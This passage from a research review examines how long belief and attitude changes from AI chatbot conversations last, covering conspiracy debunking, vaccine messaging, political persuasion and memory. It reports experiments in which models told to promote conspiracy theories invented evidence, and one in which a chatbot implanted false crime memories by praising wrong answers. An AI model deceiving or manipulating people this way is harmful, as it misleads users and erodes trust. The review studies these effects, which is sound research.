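The abstract of an earlier version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* described this result as treated participants being half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second incident. When many people hold a belief, however, halving the odds reduces the share of believers by noticeably less than half. If 50% of the control group gave the conspiratorial answer, an odds ratio of 0.52 would put the treated group at about 34%, a drop of about a third. Also, only 270 of the believers returned, and the researchers had not preregistered this experiment's analysis.

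The researchers did register the Kirk follow-up, but its results were weaker. About a month after the conversations, 872 of the believers answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Those who had discussed their theory about Kirk's death were no less suspicious about the church shooting (a difference of 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that secret groups control world events. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers reweighted the sample to account for dropout.

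The researchers also used a version of the regression from the election experiment to estimate that 12% of the immediate change in people's beliefs about Kirk's death carried over to their beliefs about the church shooting, and 19% to general conspiracy beliefs. Both figures were statistically significant, but, as in that experiment, careless clicks could produce them even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers call the estimates only suggestive.

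The follow-ups test whether one debunking makes people more sceptical in general, and it seems to do so slightly in some cases. They don't measure retention, because nobody asked the participants again about the first shooting or about Kirk. A person could have fully kept their new view of Kirk's death and still suspected a cover-up in Michigan.

### Vaccine chatbots and written fact-checks

Other corrections have faded faster. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging*, Sehgal and colleagues (2025) recruited 930 parents in the US, Canada and Britain who were hesitant to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Some parents talked with a chatbot for about three minutes, some read official public health material, and some received no message. Right afterwards, parents who used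 a chatbot were 7 to 10 points more inclined to vaccinate, on a 100-point scale, than parents who received no message. This effect had faded by the 15-day follow-up, while the effect of the official material was still present at 45 days.

The trial included two chatbots, one that wrote short conversational replies and one that wrote in the model's usual longer style. The conversational chatbot did worse than the official material from the start, but the other did about as well as the official material at first. If measurement had stopped there, the longer-style chatbot and the official material would have seemed equally good.

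Studies differ on how long the effects of human-written fact-checks last. Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada*, found that fact-checks at first reduced false beliefs about COVID-19. In later surveys of the same people, the improvement had disappeared, even among those who had seen fact-checks repeatedly. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an effect can lose most of its size and still be detectable in a large enough sample.

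### What might explain the difference

In the conspiracy conversations, unlike in an ordinary fact-check, the AI answered each person's own reasons, wrote at length and replied to objections, and the participants already held the belief firmly. Any of these differences could explain why the change lasted. *Just the Facts* removed several of them one at a time to see whether the effect shrank.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
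|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Nothing: the original kind of conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Nothing: the original kind of conversation | 14.6 |
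| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a large difference. In that condition, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. "Evidence" here means whatever the AI presents as fact, true or false, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models allowed to lie could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

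Length seems to matter much less. The AI that had to be brief wrote about half as many words, and belief fell at least as far. The back-and-forth may add something, because the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). The comparisons in the first experiment are imprecise. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, which is more than half of the whole effect, so a feature that contributed two or three points could easily have been missed.

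Every message in that table except those on the unrelated topic responded to a particular person's belief, so *Just the Facts* did not test tailoring. The Trump and Kirk experiments come closer to testing it, because one group read the same list of facts whatever their theory was. Subtracting the published effects suggests that the list lowered belief by only about one point, while the chatbot lowered it by about seven. Tailoring is an obvious explanation, but the list also gave facts about the event without arguing against anything, and reading a list takes less effort than a conversation. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations tailored to each person's claim reduced belief more than a bare statement that the claim was wrong. That comparison also varies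 more than tailoring, since a bare statement contains no evidence.

These experiments all measured belief straight after the message, so they explain why the AI's corrections are large but not necessarily why they last. Features that matter little at first can matter much more later. *Just the Facts* mentions deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, sympathetic conversations with voters. Its effects on attitudes have been unusually durable, and some researchers credit the dialogue itself. The single message that kept 79% of the effect on the day might therefore keep much less after two months, or it might keep all of it. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to a conversation or a single message and surveying them all again later. The vaccine trial came closest to this, and in it the effect of plain reading material outlasted that of the conversations, which counts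 against any simple theory that talking to an AI makes a correction last.

How firmly people held the belief may also explain the difference. The conspiracy believers had chosen their own theory, explained it in writing and rated their belief in it at around 80 out of 100 on average. Participants in fact-checking studies often judge claims that the researchers picked and that the participants may never have thought about. People who barely cared about a claim could forget both the claim and the correction, while people who have just seen their favourite argument refuted will probably remember it. But committed believers also have more reason to return to their belief, and more friends who will encourage them to.

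The evidence on firmly held beliefs also covers only the immediate effect. In the 2024 experiments, people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview still moved by 5.8 points, though this was much less than average. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory as very or extremely important and 14.7 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. People whose friends and family nearly all shared the theory moved by 7.3 points. Following up with them would help show whether social pressure pulls people back, because that pressure has no time to act during an eight-minute conversation.

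The follow-up questions also differed. Participants in the conspiracy study rated a statement about the world, often about an event decades old. Little happens in two months to change anyone's view of the Kennedy assassination. Parents in the vaccine trial reported what they intended to do for their own child, and in the following weeks they might hear from a doctor, a worried friend or a video about side effects. An intention can also weaken without any change in the belief behind it, for instance because the appointment is inconvenient. *Just the Facts* varied the belief measure in two ways, and belief fell about as much when the rated statement left out the participant's own evidence, and when people gave their first rating before explaining that evidence. But no trial here measured both a belief and an intention in the same people and followed both over time, so the difference between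 the conspiracy and vaccine results could come from the questions as easily as from the conversations.

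## How long political persuasion lasts

People who argued with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed still believed it less two months later. The effects of AI conversations about politics have faded faster. In one study, about 40% of the change in people's policy attitudes remained after a month, and in another, about 15% remained after ten months.

### From a week to a month

Warmer feelings towards the other party can fade within days. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with an AI for five minutes, some about how Republicans think about environmental policy and the rest about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but most of this effect was gone a week later. The small effect that remained was strongest among the most extreme partisans. The researchers had expected a large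 drop, because people form their view of the other party over years and the media presumably reinforce it every day.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that presented one party's view of an issue. Some participants heard something unexpected, such as the other party agreeing with them. This reduced polarisation at first, but more than two weeks later the researchers found no persistent effect on their main outcomes.

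*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a small study, found no fading over two weeks. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued about moral questions and with a neutral one. The gap between the two on the study's index of persuasion was 0.107 immediately afterward and 0.128 two weeks later. But the later gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), even after the researchers removed two outliers. With 47 people returning, this is weak evidence that the effect held steady, let alone that it grew.

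Hackenburg and colleagues studied policy attitudes in a much larger project. In the first of their three experiments with UK adults, they re-surveyed participants a month after each had discussed a policy with GPT-4o. In one round of conversations, on ten proposals picked partly because public support for them was middling, 36% of the effect remained. In the other round, on a much broader set of proposals, 42% remained. Both estimates use only people who answered both times.

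By a rough calculation from the published figures, GPT-4o's immediate effect was nine or ten points, which would leave three or four after a month. Participants were debriefed at the end of the original session, which may have undone some of the persuasion, as in the 2024 election experiment. The estimate from that experiment, that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, is similar but much less certain.

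### Eighteen weeks: the kidney-market experiment

Sheen (2025) followed the same people for eighteen weeks in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo. Its main topic is whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Sheen chose this partly because most economists support the idea and most of the public does not, so any persuasion would move people towards expert opinion.

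In the first study, 632 Americans rated legal kidney markets from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). A control group then wrote a paragraph about their own view. The others spent about four minutes with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which argued for the markets in one of four ways. It appealed to the overall good of society (utilitarian), to moral duties (deontological) or to emotion, or it told a story (narrative). Participants rated the markets again after one week (499 people), seven weeks (449) and eighteen weeks (350).

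The table gives the p-value for each comparison. Values below 0.05 count as statistically significant. The first four rows compare people's attitudes to their own starting attitudes. The last row compares everyone who talked with the chatbot to the control group.

| Comparison | Immediately | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
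| Deontological | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Emotional | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Narrative | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| All chatbot groups against control | under 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The thesis concludes that only narrative arguments were still effective at seven weeks. But the narrative and utilitarian results fell just on either side of the threshold for statistical significance. By eighteen weeks, their effects were almost identical, at 0.24 and 0.25 standard deviations. Sheen also compared the groups' changes directly and found no significant difference at any follow-up. The data therefore don't show that the effects of narrative arguments last longer than those of other arguments.

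They also don't show that the persuasion lasted eighteen weeks. Scores among people who had talked with the chatbot rose from 3.95 before the conversation to 4.27 at the last follow-up, a significant change, while the control group's went from 3.61 to 3.57. The chatbot group's change was therefore 0.36 points higher than the control group's, compared with a little over half a point immediately after the conversations. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the later difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the whole effect might have survived, or none of it. Sheen's claim of long-term change relies on comparing people with their own earlier answers, not with the control group.

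The second study used GPT-4o and added free trade as a topic. It had 867 participants, of whom 678 returned after a week. The chatbot explained either why the participant's own party supported the policy or why the rival party opposed it. Both approaches increased support immediately, and people were no harder to persuade on free trade than on kidney markets, although Sheen had expected them to hold firmer views on it. A week later, people who had talked with the chatbot were still more favourable than at the start. But the control group seemed to have moved in the same direction, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.10).

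Sheen also asked people what they remembered. Those who reported a more vivid memory of the conversation had changed slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but how accurately they recalled the arguments made no difference.

### Ten months: AI and human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In its first three studies, people discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to professional canvassers and world-champion debaters, and the AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

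In September 2026, the researchers invited all 4,055 participants back, and 2,782 (69%) re-rated the proposals they had discussed, a median of ten months after the conversation. The table gives persuasion effects in points at both times, estimated from the same conversations. The immediate lead in the last row and the share of it that remained come from subtracting and dividing the published figures.

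| | Immediately | At follow-up (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead over humans | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

AI had a detectable effect after all that time and human persuaders did not, but this may be only because AI's effect was larger to begin with. If the humans had kept 14% of their effect, as AI did, about one point would have remained, which is well inside their interval. The result therefore doesn't show that persuasion by AI fades more slowly, and the researchers conclude only that AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as humans did.

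AI's own retention is also uncertain. Dividing the ends of its interval by 12.9 gives about 3% to 26%. Because the lower end is close to zero, the result could depend on choices about the analysis. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models preregistered for the original studies, which left them less room to pick a favourable method. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with AI and with humans, and AI's lead remained when the researchers accounted for dropout by reweighting the data and by calculating bounds.

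The ten-month figure includes participants in the third study, who answered after only five months. That study supplied about 28% of the original conversations. If the effect was still shrinking at five months, including these participants raised the average, and the true figure at ten months is lower than 1.9.

Many participants also took part several times, averaging about four conversations each. These were usually on different proposals, but some people discussed the same proposal in more than one study. Someone in the control group for a proposal could therefore have heard an AI argue for it later, which would narrow the gap between the groups at follow-up.

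The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or as people telling them what they wanted to hear. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may have been politeness.

### Donations several months later

Hackenburg and colleagues found a weak link between attitudes and petition signing, so how long attitudes last may be a poor guide to how long behaviour lasts. A fourth study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured behaviour directly. Participants talked about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

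AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. People who had talked with AI gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked with canvassers (−2.2 to 5.0). AI's lead was initially 14.7 pence, so at most about a third of it remained, and possibly none.

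This result is not quite comparable with the attitude results, which come from people rating the same proposal twice. Someone who gives to a charity in spring and declines in autumn may still think the charity is excellent but feel they have done their share. The second decision measures whether the conversation made people more willing to give again.

Save the Children kept the money from the first donation, even if the donors soon felt no more generous than anyone else. A short-lived persuasion effect can have permanent consequences when people make a decision during or just after a conversation, such as buying something or signing a contract.

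### The shape of the decay

The one-month and ten-month results raise the question of how fast persuasion fades. A natural first guess is a constant half-life, as in radioactive decay, where the effect loses the same proportion every month:

share left after t months = (share left after one month)^t

If 40% remains after one month, ten months should leave almost nothing:

0.40^10 ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

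An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point. Working backwards from the ten-month result, in which about 15% remained, gives the opposite problem:

0.15^(1/10) ≈ 0.83, or 83%

That is twice what Hackenburg and colleagues found after one month. The results conflict even at the bottom of the ten-month estimate's interval. If only 3% remained after ten months, a constant half-life implies that about 70% should have remained after one month.

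A fast loss followed by a slow one would fit both results. Part of the effect might disappear within days or weeks, while the rest lasts for many months. Two data points can't determine the exact curve, though, and quite different ones pass through both:

| Assumed pattern | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything halves every 23 days | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Everything halves every 3.7 months | 83% | 57% | 15% |
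| 55% goes within a month, and the rest halves every 6.4 months | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 15% is permanent, and the rest halves every 17 days | 40% | 17% | 15% |

The last two patterns fit equally well, but one leaves nearly twice as much persuasion as the other at three months. After ten months, the effect eventually dies out in one pattern but never does in the other. In both, someone waiting for persuasion to wear off would see more of it fade in the first month than in the next nine.

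The comparison is only suggestive because the two figures come from different experiments. The one-month figure comes from GPT-4o, which used one of eight persuasion strategies chosen at random. The ten-month figure comes from several mostly newer models, all instructed to argue with information. The later experiment also had longer conversations, and its debaters had voted on which proposals to include. Any of these differences could affect how long a change lasts. Each effect could have had a constant half-life, but the one in the earlier experiment would have had to fade nearly five times as fast.

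Studies that measured the same people several times offer some evidence that persuasion fades more slowly as time passes. In Sheen's first study, the difference between the chatbot and control groups fell from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.26 in the first week. At that rate, almost nothing would have remained after seven weeks, but the estimate then was 0.14. The interval around the seven-week estimate includes zero, so this is at most weak evidence of a slowdown.

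*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Coppock and colleagues on newspaper opinion pieces, in which about half of the effect disappeared in ten days and the rest remained for up to a month. If the effect had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth would have been left after a month.

To settle the question for AI, researchers would need to randomise people once and survey them at several dates. Ideally, each survey would go to a different random subset, so that no one's answers are influenced by having taken an earlier survey.

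### Advertisements, articles and doorstep conversations

The effects of older persuasion methods also vary a lot in how long they last. Those of campaign advertisements are among the shortest-lived. Baum and colleagues cite earlier research that found these effects fade fairly quickly, with only a small part remaining. They report similar results for messages about climate change and crime.

Their own experiments tested articles and video clips from partisan news outlets. The first surveyed 7,393 Americans, some of whom read a short article for or against legalising marijuana, while others read about grocery shopping. The researchers surveyed them again one and two weeks later, and 4,526 people remained at the end. Two further experiments used articles and clips about breaking up large technology companies. Across the three experiments, effects could last about a week, although some of the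 evidence was only suggestive.

Door-to-door canvassing is the usual example of persuasion that lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites field experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long conversations. The human persuaders in the AI study instead typed messages to strangers who were taking a paid survey, so the finding that their effect had faded to 0.4 points doesn't contradict the canvassing results. Conversations between people don't always have lasting effects, though. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* cites research on single conversations between supporters of opposing parties, in which the effects had faded by three months.

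The effects of AI conversations seem to fall within this range. Roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, which is about the same as for opinion articles and more than for advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model when they measured both immediately. Because conversations start with a larger effect, they may also have a larger effect later, even if the share that remains is no higher.

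### What repeated conversations do

All the follow-ups so far were done after one conversation, or after a few on different subjects. But many people talk with chatbots every week, and if they keep returning to the same subject, the effect may never have time to fade.

Suppose people have one conversation a month, each conversation adds nine points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. Just before the second conversation, 3.6 points remain. After many months, the effect levels off at 15 points right after each conversation and 6 points right before the next. Repetition would therefore raise the lowest point by about two-thirds.

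Later conversations probably add less than the first. The second may repeat arguments the person has already heard, and the people who were easiest to persuade may have already changed their views. Baum and colleagues describe a study of partisan news by Levendusky in which a second exposure polarised people further, but by less than the first. Another study found that repeated exposure added nothing.

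Baum and colleagues wanted to measure this build-up but concluded that they would need an unrealistic number of participants. They would have to compare people who had two doses with people who had one, and the second dose is likely to add less than the first, whose effect is already small. AI conversations might make such an experiment more practical, because their immediate effects are often large.

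The closest thing to one is Talk2AI, a panel study of repeated conversations. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italian adults talk with an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed the same topic every week (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) with the same model, one of four that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After every conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they held to their initial arguments, and said how much the conversation had changed their views.

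Most ratings of conviction stayed close to the previous week's, and people who began with strong convictions rarely moved to weaker ones. Participants were more willing to say that a conversation had changed their opinion. The researchers point out that someone can feel influenced by an argument and still keep their original position. Asking people whether a conversation changed their mind may therefore give a different answer from measuring their opinion before and after it.

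The study doesn't rule out an effect from repetition. It had no control group, and it first measured conviction only after the first conversation. If that conversation had weakened someone's conviction and the next three kept it there, the ratings would look stable. The design may also have encouraged resistance, because the chat window offered participants ready-made replies for challenging the AI, such as telling it that something it wrote was incorrect.

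Dropout also limits the findings. The researchers invited 2,545 people and 814 completed all four conversations, so the results describe people who were willing to keep talking. The researchers did not survey participants again after the last conversation. Carrillo and colleagues recommend adding delayed follow-ups and real decisions, since their donation measure was hypothetical.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also lists as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or compound it. A monthly conversation might only restore what had faded, so that each one starts from the same place. Or it might increase the part of the change that fades slowly, so that people would keep more after the fourth conversation than after the first, even if they never talked with the AI again. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving people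 either one conversation or four on the same subject, then asking everyone what they think several months after their last one.

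## Why some changes last, and why lasting does not show truth

Corrections of conspiracy theories kept nearly all of their effect for two months, while the effect of a vaccine chatbot faded within 15 days. Psychologists were trying to explain differences like this long before chatbots existed. Their explanations matter for ratings because most of the things that make a belief last have little to do with whether it is true, so a belief's survival for months does not show that it is true.

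### Thinking about the arguments

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model partly to explain why some attitude changes outlast others. In the model, people who are able and willing to think about a message compare its arguments with what they already know and look for objections, while people who are tired or uninterested rely on a shortcut, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Petty and Cacioppo predicted that a change of mind would last longer if it came from careful thought.

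Chaiken (1980) tested a similar idea by varying the number of arguments in a message and how likeable the speaker was. When people cared little about the issue, one argument from a likeable speaker persuaded them more than five from an unlikeable one. When they cared a lot, the five arguments were slightly more persuasive. Opinion changes that came from the arguments lasted longer than changes that came from liking the speaker.

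In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as the human debaters did (14% against 5%). The researchers had reasoned, in line with this theory, that the AI's effect might fade faster because people talking with it had more to take in and no pause in which to think of objections. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

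That is only weak evidence against the theory. Both percentages are so uncertain that the AI's effect could really have faded faster. Participants also had up to four minutes to reply to each message, so they could have read even the long ones carefully.

The AI also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A careful reader might find one claim that convinces them, while an uninterested reader might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The researchers couldn't tell which was happening. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the careful reader will stay persuaded for longer, even if both are equally persuaded at first. One experiment included an AI limited to human speed and message length. Comparing how long the effects of the limited and unlimited versions lasted would test the theory better than comparing AI with people.

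### Remembering the verdict but not the reasons

People's agreement with a message seems to fade more slowly than their memory of its arguments. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled experiments that measured people's opinions right after a message and again, typically two or three weeks later. Memory for the message's content fell by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, while agreement with messages from credible sources fell by only 0.21. The two figures come from partly different experiments and measure different things, but the gap is large. This fits Sheen's finding that accurate recall of the chatbot's arguments made no difference to attitude change.

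Some changes probably last because people reach a verdict while they read and remember it later. They may also remember their own reactions ("I hadn't thought of that") better than what prompted them. If so, a change in belief can easily last after people have forgotten the reasons for it.

This would make some false beliefs hard to correct. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to support a road charge by citing a city where traffic fell by 40%, and a newspaper later reports that the figure was invented. They may reconsider if they remember that the figure convinced them, but if they remember only that they support the charge, the article gives them no obvious reason to.

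### Forgetting where a claim came from

Persuasion can also grow with time. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. Hovland's team called this the sleeper effect. They first suggested that soldiers had discounted the film because of who made it, then forgotten who made it. When later experiments showed that people could still name an untrustworthy source, the team proposed that people remember both the source and the message but stop connecting them. A more recent theory is that the reason to doubt the message loses influence faster than the message does.

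Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis found the effect only in certain conditions. When people had a reason to doubt a message, their agreement with it rose by 0.08 standard deviations over time. Agreement rose by the same amount in control groups that had seen no message, so on average the doubted messages didn't gain influence. But when people had the knowledge or motivation to think about the message and learned the reason for doubt only afterwards, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations. Disclaimers placed after the message produced a rise of 0.22.

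An AI persuasion experiment that ends with a debriefing has much in common with those conditions, because participants follow a strong case and only afterwards learn that the AI was instructed to persuade them. If the sleeper effect occurs, the debriefing should reverse some of the persuasion, and part of what was lost should return as the debriefing's influence fades. The election experiment and the one-month study of UK policy attitudes couldn't detect this pattern, because they measured opinions before the debriefing and again weeks later, but not immediately after it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warning labels on fake news, which helped only briefly before readers' bias returned.

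The opposite combination, a weak message from a credible source, can also become more persuasive over time. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) showed students advertisements for an invented student party. Some saw trustworthy candidates make weak promises, such as installing cameras so that students could check the queue at the registrar's office from home. When the researchers had drawn students' attention to the candidates, support for the party grew over the next 45 minutes. A further experiment found similar growth over two weeks.

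In the equivalent case with AI, a user who trusts the system would notice that its argument for a particular laptop is weak, but a few weeks later would remember only that it recommended the laptop. A poor answer would then be more persuasive after a delay. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

### Counter-arguments and other people

What people hear after a conversation can also undo its effect, but rough estimates suggest that much of the fading happens without opposing arguments. If those arguments were the main cause, persuasion should fade fastest on subjects that people hear argued about every day. The conspiracy results fit this prediction, since few people come across new arguments about the moon landing in a typical month. But few people come across arguments about selling kidneys either, and in Sheen's first study the chatbot's effect on that subject appeared to shrink by more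 than a third in a week. The election experiment also fits the prediction poorly. Its participants were in the middle of a presidential campaign, yet they kept about a third of the effect after a month, not much less than the roughly 40% that Britons kept on ordinary policy questions.

After talking with an AI, people also go back to their friends and families. Wood (2000) pointed out in *Attitude change* that persuasion experiments typically give detailed arguments to people who are alone, while research on social influence usually tells people little more than what someone else thinks, but in a setting where they may interact with others. A chat with an AI is an extreme example of private persuasion. If the people around them pull them back toward their old view, the effect should fade most among those whose friends hold that view, and hardly at all among those who know nobody who mentions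 the subject. None of the AI studies with a follow-up reports comparing these groups.

### Persuading people of things that are false

A belief change that lasts because the reader thought carefully can still be wrong. Of the explanations for lasting change, careful thought is the most likely to favor true beliefs, because a careful reader should reject bad arguments. But readers can only check a claim against what they already know, and an AI can invent evidence faster than anyone can check it.

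*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* fact-checked the claims of its persuaders, who varied widely in accuracy. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with readers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with readers feeling they had learned a lot. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the persuaders' accuracy.

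In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. Each person then chatted with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. Because people started out undecided, the AI had about as much room to raise belief as to lower it.

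The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in three of the experiments and required it to use only accurate claims in the other. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| AI model | Rise when arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing for it | Fall when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 27% | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 23% | 12.9 |
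| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 6% | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 41% | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 89% | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 82% | 18.5 |

When the models could lie, neither side had a consistent advantage. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14.0 points. That drop reflects how OpenAI had trained the model, and it doesn't show that the participants would have resisted a model that complied.

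Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. It still raised belief slightly. An AI can mislead people by choosing suggestive true facts and leaving out the context. In the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. So checking each claim in an answer doesn't establish that the conclusion is right.

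On some measures, the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, the share rose by no more than nine points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they endorse in public than about what they believe.

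In the first two experiments, participants thought the AI arguing for the conspiracy theory made stronger arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative than the AI arguing against it. In the first experiment, its arguments scored 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the other AI's. The researchers suggest that this may be because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so one AI was agreeing with them and the other was contradicting them. Anyone using these immediate ratings to choose between the two systems would have picked the one that misled people.

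### What correction did, and what nobody measured

Everyone who had talked with a conspiracy-promoting AI then read a notice that it might have used false information. They also had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that level.

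False beliefs that are a few minutes old are therefore easy to correct, at least when the correction answers every false claim. Participants may have lowered their ratings partly out of politeness, because they had just learned that the researchers had misled them and could guess what answer was expected. They gave their last rating right after the correction, so the experiments don't show whether its effect lasted. The sleeper effect suggests that some of the conspiracy belief could return, since the correction came last and the original case had been persuasive. But people who have seen the evidence refuted have less reason to return to the belief than people who have only learned that the source was unreliable.

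The experiments also can't show how long the conspiracy beliefs would have lasted without a correction. It would be hard to justify letting people go home believing an invented story about chemtrails in order to ask them about it two months later. This leaves a gap in the evidence on persistence, because the most informative follow-ups concern either attitudes on which people reasonably disagree or corrections of false beliefs.

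### False memories after a week

The one follow-up of false beliefs that a chatbot encouraged is Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), which concerns details of a crime. In the study, 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop. An "AI police chatbot" then questioned a quarter of them, and five of its questions contained false details. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. If the person accepted the false detail, the chatbot praised the answer and elaborated on it. One participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

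Other participants were asked the same leading questions in a survey or by a chatbot that gave no feedback, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then answered questions about what they had seen, and 194 of them answered again a week later. The table shows how often people falsely remembered the five details.

| Group | Immediately | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |
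| Chatbot without feedback | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |

Chan and colleagues concluded that the false memories from the chatbot with feedback had stayed constant, which is true of that group on its own. But the control group's false memories nearly doubled over the week, perhaps because the first round of questions had suggested details such as the tattoo. The gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4, so about 64% of it remained. That figure is very uncertain because each group had only around 50 people. By a rough calculation, the true gap after a week could have been anywhere from 7 to 26 points.

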